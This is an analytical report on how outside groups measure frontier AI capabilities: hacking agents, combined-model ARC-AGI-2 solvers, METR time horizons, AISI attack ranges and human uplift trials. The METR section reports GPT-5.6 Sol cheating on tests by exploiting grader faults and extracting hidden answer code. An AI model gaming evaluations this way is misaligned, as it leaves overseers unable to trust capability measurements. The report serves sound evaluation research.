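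Access of this kind could remove several causes of disagreement between scores. If OpenAI still had the December version of o3 when it released the final one in April 2025, an evaluator inside the company could have run both on the same problems with the same budget. An evaluator with access to the company's private results could tell whether an outside finding was new, which would test the bottleneck claim directly. However, Charnock and colleagues do not list more accurate capability measurement among the first priorities for embedded evaluators. They recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as their developers intend.

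Embedded work could even reduce capability testing, because few organisations are qualified to do either and they may have to take staff away from tests of new models. It also creates another way for information to reach competitors, because an evaluator who has worked inside one company could later take a job at another and bring useful methods, even if nobody publishes a result. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They point out that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move to a rival straight away.

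## Elicitation experiments by outsiders

Outsiders without internal access to a company can still build a better harness for its finished model, and may find capabilities that all of the company's own tests missed because of poor elicitation.

### GPT-5 in a hacking agent

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it rated the model's cybersecurity ability below High. In OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, where a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text, GPT-5 did about as well as the older o3, or slightly worse. In its cyber ranges, which imitate whole networks, GPT-5 could not complete any scenario without help. OpenAI added that these results were probably lower bounds, because better elicitation could "substantially increase observed performance".

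De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, gave a very different picture on 15 August. Their company, XBOW, sells automated penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a customer's website to find flaws before criminals do. XBOW's agent has tools built for language models, specialised sub-agents for different kinds of flaw, a coordinator that directs them and software that checks each finding. De Moor and Ziegler replaced the agent's mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini with GPT-5 and kept the rest of the agent the same.

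| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other version's findings that it found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median number of steps to a working result | 24 | 17 |
| False alarms for one type of flaw | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also repeated a live demonstration it had given on real websites a week earlier. The GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many sites in the same time.

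The claim of a doubling is based on the results from real websites, since the benchmark score rose by a factor of only 1.4. If the second row compares one run of each version, then for every 100 flaws the old version found, the new one found 70 of the same flaws and about 230 others, or three times as many in all. But readers can't judge how much of this is chance, because the text doesn't include the number of flaws or websites. The absence of false alarms could also mean little, because a version with a true false-alarm rate of 18% would have about a 14% chance of producing none in ten findings. The websites may also have changed during the week between the two demonstrations.

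XBOW has a commercial interest in the result. It built the benchmark, the agent and the checking software, and the post advertises its platform. It still has good reason to compare models honestly, because it uses models from several companies and choosing a worse one would hurt its own product. Its commercial interest is a bigger problem for its claim that its platform brought out GPT-5's ability. That claim needed a control. XBOW could have run GPT-5 on the same benchmark with a plain harness, but it reports no such test.

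### Model or harness

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared it with a mixture of Sonnet and Gemini. Both results could be right if o3 would also have beaten that mixture. De Moor and Ziegler write that they "didn't get much joy out of o3", but they give no score. If o3 did badly in their agent, OpenAI's tests failed to distinguish two models that performed very differently in XBOW's.

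XBOW used the same agent in both runs, so the gain between them came from the model. The harness still affects how large such a gain looks. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) reports that XBOW typically stops an attempt after 80 steps. GPT-5 could write long, correct sequences of commands and so do more in each step. A harness that limited tokens or money instead of steps might have shown a smaller improvement.

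OpenAI's scoring may have hidden some of the improvement too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company runs each capture-the-flag exercise 16 times and reports pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. If OpenAI scored GPT-5 this way, an exercise that a model solved on 20% of attempts would have scored 93%, and doubling the model's success rate to 40% would have raised the score only to 99.8%. XBOW reported that GPT-5 found flaws more consistently, which is a kind of improvement that pass@12 barely measures.

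GPT-5 could also do well without an elaborate harness. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research entered it in three live hacking contests and reported the results in *GPT-5 at CTFs*. They either pasted the challenges into ChatGPT with a very short prompt or used Codex. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 teams in the most prestigious contest, 49th of 474 in another and 43rd of 518 in the third. The organisers had written new challenges for the contests, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

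These rankings suggest that much of GPT-5's ability did not depend on XBOW's platform. They can't show that GPT-5 was better than o3, because o3 did not compete. The researchers also helped the model a little by sometimes showing ChatGPT an error message when its first solution failed. The three solutions they describe in detail came from GPT-5 Pro, which uses more computing power than the version OpenAI had compared with o3.

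Testers can separate the model's contribution from the harness's by running the old and new models in both harnesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which reports the success rate of whichever harness worked best, shows why the older model matters. It found that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most serious flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, and concluded that the previous generation already had this ability. A tester who had run only Sol could easily have reported the ability as a new danger.

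### What OpenAI did next

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High ability in cybersecurity. GPT-5 therefore went without these safeguards for more than six months after XBOW's post. XBOW had not asked OpenAI to treat GPT-5 differently, and de Moor and Ziegler wrote that they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment.

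By the time it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI was running tests that looked more like XBOW's work. In one, the model attacks web applications without seeing their source code, and OpenAI scores single attempts to measure consistency. Another, called VulnLMP, uses a harness that pursues many lines of investigation in parallel, sometimes for days, and checks the results separately. GPT-5.5 found credible weaknesses in well-protected software this way but did not turn any of them into a complete working attack.

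XBOW may have influenced these tests, but OpenAI had its own reasons to build them. It ran VulnLMP to check whether GPT-5.5 had reached Critical ability, which it would have needed to do even without XBOW's post. The test first appeared in the GPT-5.5 card, eight months after that post, and during those months OpenAI's models had become much better at its older exercises.

OpenAI gave XBOW early access to GPT-5.5, and XBOW tested it for a couple of weeks before the release (Ziegler, 2026, *GPT-5.5: Mythos-Like Hacking, Open To All*). XBOW was one of nearly 200 early-access partners that gave OpenAI feedback. On XBOW's benchmark of known flaws in open-source programs, GPT-5 had missed 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 had missed 18%. GPT-5.5 missed 10%, and it did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. GPT-5 had solved 79% of the tasks the previous August, so XBOW had probably made the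 benchmark harder since then.

This time, OpenAI's own tests also showed a clear improvement. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of 15 cyber-range scenarios, while GPT-5.4 Thinking completed 11. But GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher than earlier models on OpenAI's web-application test, so XBOW's results may have added information about its web-application capability. OpenAI could also learn of these results before the release, whereas in August 2025 XBOW published its results after GPT-5 was on sale.

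### Combining rival models

The mixture of Sonnet and Gemini in XBOW's old agent was itself an elicitation discovery. In the spring of 2025, Ziegler tried picking one of two models at random to act at each step. The models shared one conversation, and each processed the other's messages as its own. On fixed benchmarks with a limited number of steps, the agent's success rate rose from 25% to 40% and soon afterwards to 55%.

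Some of that gain could have come from giving each task to two different models, so Ziegler also compared pairs of complete attempts. Two attempts with Sonnet solved 57.5% of tasks between them, and one with Sonnet plus one with Gemini solved 57.2%. Two attempts that each switched between the models solved 68.8%, so switching within an attempt helped more than trying each model separately.

When Ziegler combined two models from the same company, the combination performed only about as well as the average of the two. Anthropic could have tried every combination of its own models without finding the effect. XBOW compared models from rival companies as a normal part of its business, though Anthropic could test Gemini too.

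Johan Land, an independent researcher, combined models on a larger scale to solve ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and is allowed two guesses. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle, 21 with GPT-5.2, seven with Gemini 3 and one with Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts treat the puzzle as text, some as a picture and some as a programming problem. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and choose the two final guesses.

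The ARC Prize Foundation tested the system on 120 non-public puzzles and announced the result on 3 February 2026.

| System | Who built it | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies' models combined | Land | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with added refinement | Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | OpenAI | 52.9% | $1.90 |
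| Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | Google | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land reports a single run, because each full run cost him about $2,400. With 120 puzzles, the score has a margin of error of about 8 points, much smaller than his lead of almost 19. The official run may have understated the system's ability. ARC Prize used a privacy setting that prevented the models from running and correcting their code as they worked, and OpenAI's service was unstable at the time.

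Land's own figures suggest that the judging supplied a small part of the gain, although he considers it central to the method. In a separate run that he analysed, the system solved 128 of 167 public test grids. The judges' selections solved seven more grids than the two most common answers would have, and the judges solved one more by assembling an answer that no attempt had produced. Without judges, the system would still have solved about 120, or 72%. Most of its advantage probably came from making many varied attempts, which researchers had known for years to be helpful.

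The judges sometimes picked a correct answer that a vote would have missed. On one grid, 12 attempts gave the same wrong answer, eight gave another wrong answer, and only one was right. The judges included the right answer in their two guesses.

### What Google could have learned

Nine days after ARC Prize announced Land's result, 9to5Google reported that a newer version of Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%. Google could not have trained and tested the model in nine days. Even if it had known about Land's system when he submitted it in mid-December, it would have had only about eight weeks. Google was almost certainly well on its way to the higher score already.

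Land's score also contained little information about Google's own model. Gemini made only seven of the 29 attempts and did none of the judging, so most of the result depended on GPT-5.2. His paper could still have given Google's engineers some practical ideas. Slightly distorted pictures of the grids worked better than exact ones, possibly because exact pictures led the models to read off each cell instead of looking at shapes. Detailed instructions on how to reason worsened performance on the hardest puzzles. Google may have already known these things, but finding them out would have taken some effort.

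Poetiq's result is better evidence of something Google had missed, because this outside company used Gemini 3 Pro and no other model. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq's method, which repeatedly revises the model's solution in response to feedback, raised its score from 31% to 54%. Google's own high-effort version of Gemini 3 scored 45.1% and cost two and a half times as much per puzzle. ARC Prize noted that all four major AI laboratories were by then reporting ARC-AGI scores with new models, so Google had a strong incentive to publish a better result if it had one.

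But even if Google didn't know about the 54% result, it almost certainly knew the general idea. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, calls this kind of repeated refinement the defining theme of the year. A developer would also have had trouble deciding which outsider to copy. Poetiq succeeded by revising solutions, while Land found that revision narrowed the range of ideas and made his system worse. He never compared the two approaches with equal computing budgets, so his finding doesn't settle which works better.

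Land predicted that the advantage of combinations like his would shrink as individual models improved. His score gave governments and the public an indication of what a single product would be able to do, but only nine days in advance.

### The case of chain of thought

Chain-of-thought prompting is probably the best-known example of getting much more out of an existing model. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues published evidence that models did better on reasoning problems when told to think step by step. Anyone could try this without training a new model. If AI companies learned about it from such papers, published work on elicitation must have helped them considerably.

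Christiano thinks the discovery mattered less than this. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he writes that several people independently found the technique within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. He believes it failed to spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and because it did not yet work very well. Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time, so he was in a position to know, though outsiders cannot check his account.

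His history is strong evidence that the idea would have spread without any particular paper, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had nothing to learn from the published experiments. Staff who discuss a technique before a model exists cannot know how much it will help that model, and if the technique worked badly on GPT-3, someone had to try it again on later models. A company could still learn from careful measurements that an idea it had set aside was now worth using.

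OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5. It wrote in the system card that a better harness might raise the scores substantially, so it knew that its tests could be understating the model's abilities, and XBOW estimated by how much. De Moor and Ziegler suspect that GPT-5's training emphasized writing long command scripts. If so, some of the staff who trained the model may have known about this skill and expected a large effect, even if the tests in the system card failed to measure it.

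### New or only unpublished

A company's incentives are one clue to whether it already knew about an outside result. AI companies like to advertise high scores on ARC-AGI-2, so a company that doesn't publish one probably hasn't achieved it or thinks it would cost too much. A high score on a hacking test, however, can oblige the company to add expensive safeguards and may alarm the public. The absence of a higher hacking score from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI had never seen one.

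A developer's later changes to its methods are also evidence of outside influence, especially if they are specific. Almost every developer eventually tries more attempts, longer reasoning and better tools, so OpenAI's use of a parallel hacking harness is weak evidence of where the idea came from. If Google described feeding Gemini slightly distorted pictures of puzzle grids, Land's paper would be a much more likely source. An acknowledgement is stronger evidence still. OpenAI, for example, credited ARC Prize with prompting its investigation of the missing memory on ARC-AGI-3.

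An embedded evaluator could usually tell from the company's records whether a result was new to the developer. In this case, the evaluator would look up GPT-5's best hacking results from before 15 August 2025. Other outsiders could ask the developer for a written prediction before showing it the score. If OpenAI had predicted about 60% on XBOW's benchmark, the actual 79% would have been news to it, whereas a prediction of 78% would have meant that it already understood what GPT-5 could do in such a system, regardless of what its published tests had found.

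## New kinds of task built outside the laboratories

Besides improving elicitation, which raises a model's score on the kinds of test its developer already runs, outsiders can measure things that existing tests leave out. Even a very large private suite may contain nothing comparable. Since 2025, outside groups have measured the length of the jobs a model can finish, whether it can take over a whole computer network, whether it helps programmers and laboratory novices, and whether it can do original research.

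### Human time as a unit

A percentage score on a benchmark has little meaning outside that benchmark. A model that scores 60% on one test might score 10% on another, and neither score measures how much of a person's work the model could do. METR's time horizon expresses this in hours of human work. It also puts very weak and very strong models on one scale, which a single benchmark can't do if the weak ones score zero and the strong ones score 100%.

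Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research. In one of the shortest, the model identifies which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. Longer ones include fixing a fault in a physics simulation (nine minutes) and making a financial program run 30 times faster (eight hours). Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR defined each task's length as the average time of the people who succeeded, and estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had completed while being timed. It then had each AI model attempt every task about eight times.

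METR fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so the chance of success is 50%. METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the results.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was typically four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and a ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, so with that β it should succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 22 minutes and 20% of tasks that take about nine hours.

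The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly two hours for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR trusts this trend more than any single model's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to include easy ones will overstate every model's horizon but barely change the rate of growth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique based on METR's later suite of 228 tasks, reports that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well overall, with a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes.

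The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. When METR gave contractors some real jobs from its own software projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' success rates matched the contractors' times. A job that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer between 27 minutes and an hour and a half, so a model with an eight-hour horizon is far from replacing a day of the maintainer's work.

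Before METR published its method, OpenAI already had the data to draw a similar graph, though only for one narrow kind of task and with estimated rather than measured times. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped to create, included estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer. METR used these estimates to check its own result and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on its own tasks. METR thinks part of the difference arose because the estimates were too short for the easiest repairs.

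Developers have since taken up the idea. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses time horizons to describe the pace of AI progress. It puts the doubling time at roughly four months and suggests that, if the trend holds, models could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI now groups its agents' work by how long a person would need to do it, although it could have come up with that independently. One contributor to the METR paper has also moved to Anthropic, which gives the company first-hand experience of the method.

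Anthropic mainly gained a unit of measurement and years of earlier results to compare its models with. It could already see its models finishing longer and longer jobs, but it would have had to time hundreds of people to measure how long those jobs were. Others would also have found a scale that one company invented for its own models less convincing.

### Running out of long tasks

The scale works only while models still fail some of the longest tasks. If a model succeeds on 90% of eight-hour tasks, the curve, with a β of 0.86, puts its 50% horizon at about 103 hours. At 95%, the horizon rises to about 244 hours. METR has few eight-hour tasks, so the results of a few attempts can more than double the estimate, and no one has checked whether the curve still holds at 100 hours.

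When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test software or using forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The result of the evaluation depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

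| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The upper end of the second interval is more than five working years. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

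The usual rule is sensible for measuring whether Sol does the work as asked. It can underrate what Sol is able to do, because a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to solve the task without it. Dropping those attempts avoids this error but left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones in software and research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore learned about Sol's capabilities from OpenAI's numbers. OpenAI may have learned something from the cheating, but it had already seen similar behaviour in its own use of the model and had told METR about it.

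The shortage of long tasks also affects forecasts. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software market, follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from the trend. This keeps out unreliable numbers, but it also removes the most capable models, which would be the first to show that progress had sped up or slowed down.

### A whole network to attack

In cybersecurity, capture-the-flag exercises test skills separately, but a real attacker has to string many steps together, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. The AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built The Last Ones, a practice range that simulates a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them.

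AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps makes the range more useful than pass-or-fail scoring would, because Opus 4.6 would otherwise have scored zero despite getting halfway.

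Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had finished The Last Ones three times and Cooling Tower never. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good checkpoints would show an increase that large about 18% of the time. Together with the first success on Cooling Tower, though, it is reasonable evidence that the newer checkpoint is more capable. AISI had only these two checkpoints to compare, whereas Anthropic can test as many as it likes.

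The computing budget had a large effect on the results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the models tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who applied AISI's standard limit for smaller exercises, 2.5 million tokens, would have concluded that no model could complete The Last Ones.

AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0). An hour-long task typically takes millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and makes the best models look closer to the rest than they are. On AISI's smaller exercises, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

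The 14-hour figure needs some caution because AISI said its longest exercise was 12 hours long. Unless it has added longer ones, the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. AISI wrote in its earlier post that without the 2.5-million limit, the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Raising the budget corrects one problem but reveals that AISI, like METR, has too few long tasks.

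More computing power raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared larger token budgets with those evaluators typically use. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 points, though they used only 12 problems. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling a budget of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points, and a medical benchmark gained about as little from a far larger increase. A developer that already uses large budgets for coding could still be underestimating its model's mathematical ability.

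On The Last Ones, three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and the newer Mythos checkpoint near the top. In AISI's April test, the earlier Mythos checkpoint was still improving at the same budget, so a larger budget might have been enough to take it further. The newer checkpoint may need a different approach to improve.

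OpenAI tested GPT-5 on its own practice networks in August 2025, so AISI did not introduce it to the idea. AISI's network, The Last Ones, may still have given OpenAI a clearer measurement. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of OpenAI's 15 scenarios, which left little room for a better model to show improvement, but it finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. The two success rates are not directly comparable because the networks and scoring rules differ.

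The Last Ones is still easier than a real target in important ways. It has no security staff trying to stop the attack, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

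### Programmers who felt faster

Time horizons and practice networks measure what a model does by itself. Most people use AI to help with their own work, and a model can be excellent at isolated tasks without saving them any time, because they may have to explain the problem, wait for an answer and correct it.

Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster, but many used artificial exercises, such as writing a basic web server. Others counted lines of code or completed changes, which can rise without anyone getting more done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) instead timed 16 programmers on their own work. They had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each one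 whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers defined each job and predicted how long it would take before they knew whether they would use AI for it, so they couldn't save the easy jobs for AI or split one job into several to look more productive. On average, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the jobs had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

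The trial had only sixteen participants, and they knew their projects so well that there was less for AI to add. Only 44% had used Cursor before. METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. It did not conclude that AI slows down programmers in general, and the result can't be applied to the much stronger agents that companies had by 2026.

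But the study also found that experienced people misjudged a tool's measured effect on work they had just done, and that finding could still hold for newer models. METR later drew on its research into such self-reports when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

METR also collected predictions from experts before it announced the result. The machine learning specialists, who included academics and staff from frontier AI companies, expected AI to shorten the work by 38%. Personal forecasts aren't the same as a company's private data, but if any of these companies had measured a similar slowdown, its forecasters either hadn't heard about it or didn't think it would apply to METR's study.

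A frontier developer could repeat this experiment more easily than METR could, because it employs hundreds of programmers and has records of their tasks. It would only have to choose at random which tasks they do without AI. However, valuable staff would have to give up a tool they like for half of their work.

### Novices in a laboratory

AI companies worry that their models could help untrained people make a biological weapon. To test for this, they mostly use written questions, such as OpenAI's 60 multiple-choice items on practical laboratory skills. A model that answers these well might still be of little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't tell when an answer is wrong.

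*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with little or no laboratory experience do biology work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions, while the rest could not use AI. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

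The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but that gap could be due to chance. They also got further through most of the procedures, even when they did not finish.

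So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't show that there was no effect.

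Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of novices would succeed with AI and 12% without it. That would have meant about 21 successes with AI and nine without, instead of the actual four and five. Both predictions were much too high, probably because the work was harder than anyone expected. However, the forecasters may have been right about how much AI would help, because their predictions implied that it would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

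The records also show that the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when participants had to choose pieces of DNA. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Those with AI became less convinced of its value as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. METR's programmers, by contrast, still believed that AI had helped them after they finished their work. Users' opinions can evidently move in either direction, so a company can't correct for them by assuming that everyone is too optimistic.

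Developers had done some work of this kind themselves. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study among earlier laboratory trials that were short, had at most ten participants, or both. The new trial was not completely independent of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large developers, helped fund it and had a seat on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over its design. Developers therefore knew that their question-and-answer tests left a gap, but they lacked a large enough trial to fill it.

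### Research without an answer key

Tests of AI research usually give a model a number to improve, such as the speed of a training program. This makes grading easy, but it doesn't test whether the model can decide which questions are worth asking or when to give up on an idea, which is much of a researcher's work. Some groups have instead submitted AI-written papers to scientific conferences. But conference reviewers are often overworked and inconsistent, and a group can submit many papers and announce only the one that gets in.

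Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided both problems with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central questions from two unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agent's work as if for a leading conference. The agent could not look up the answers because they weren't public, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

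The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access and further computing power for experiments. It could search the internet and assign work to copies of itself. It handled almost all the engineering alone, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most technical faults. But the reviewers gave its papers scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

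Most of the agent's problems came from poor judgement. On one question, it planned to explore for up to 42 hours but settled on a method after five. On the other, it tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days writing a paper arguing that what it had tried to build was impossible. On both questions, it left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent. When automatic reviewers found serious flaws, it mostly responded by adding qualifications to its claims.

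A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better. Running in OpenAI's own Codex harness, it spent its whole budget on one of the questions in just over two days. It tried many ideas and had little money left to test the best one properly. This result makes it less likely that the first agent failed only because of its harness, although the researchers put less work into setting up the second agent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews so that others could check their reading of the results. Little interpretation is needed to see that the agent exceeded the conference's page limit both times.

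Before the experiment, the team asked 12 of its collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would merit at least a weak acceptance. They were roughly right about the agent's research but underrated its engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical errors expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of them, and it did not.

OpenAI probably had a similar overall picture, since it claimed only that its automated research intern could do clearly specified jobs under human direction. The details may have been more useful. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring weaknesses, including poor use of time and a failure to go back and start again, that a developer could work on directly to improve its research agent. They also published logs from one of the two projects.

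The experiment also tests how well AI models judge research, which Anthropic relies on them to do when it measures how much research Claude leads. The agent's own reviewer never accepted its papers, but it mostly rated them weak rejections, whereas the human experts rejected them outright. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. A model may therefore recognise poor research and still rate it too highly. The sample contained no good papers, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer would have recognised one.

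Outsiders also could not test the strongest model. Anthropic had limited what Claude Fable 5 would do in advanced AI research, and the team was still seeking access to a version that might do better. Anthropic can give the same kind of question to an unrestricted model at any time, and it has a steady supply of suitable questions because its researchers are always working on papers that nobody else has seen.

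### Slow trials and quick scores

The experiments with people take far more effort than a benchmark. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours. METR's timed attempts for the first version of its time horizon took about a ninth of that, and METR could reuse them for every later model. A second laboratory trial would need new participants, because the first group now has eight weeks of practice.

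The results also arrive late. Hong and colleagues published theirs nearly eight months after the first session. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimates, the best model's horizon would have roughly quadrupled in that time. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the second half of the trial. AISI, by contrast, published its results on Mythos Preview in the same month Anthropic announced the model.

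An old result can still be useful if it concerns something that changes slowly. People will probably go on misjudging how much time a tool saves them, and novices will still need to learn to handle cells. Precise figures such as 19% or 5.2% go out of date much sooner. A government that used the laboratory trial to decide whether a late-2026 model was safe would be relying on evidence about models several generations older.

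The slow trials are also harder to use to improve a model. A developer can run a set of coding tasks on every checkpoint and keep the version that scores highest, but it can't put 153 people in a laboratory each time it changes the training data. It might still learn what to work on, for instance from the models' mistakes with DNA. Mostly, though, these trials show a company what happens when people use its models. Its private benchmarks are least likely to contain this kind of information, and its training teams can least easily turn it into a higher score.

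## What developers commission, adopt and drop

Frontier developers keep running outside benchmarks and paying outside testers. This suggests that they learn something from them, but they could have other reasons. A high score on a well-known benchmark is good publicity, and an independent tester makes a safety report more credible. A company can also train its models on outside tasks that a computer can grade.

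Each motive should lead a company to behave somewhat differently. A company seeking publicity would pick tests on which its models do well and spend little on checking the tests' accuracy. One seeking credibility would need an outsider's approval but could ignore the outsider's suggestions. One seeking training material would want thousands of tasks with answers. One seeking information would use the results in its own decisions and look for faults in the test, even when doing so didn't improve its image. A company can have all these motives at once, so a single case can show at most that one of them is not the whole explanation.

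### How SWE-bench became a standard

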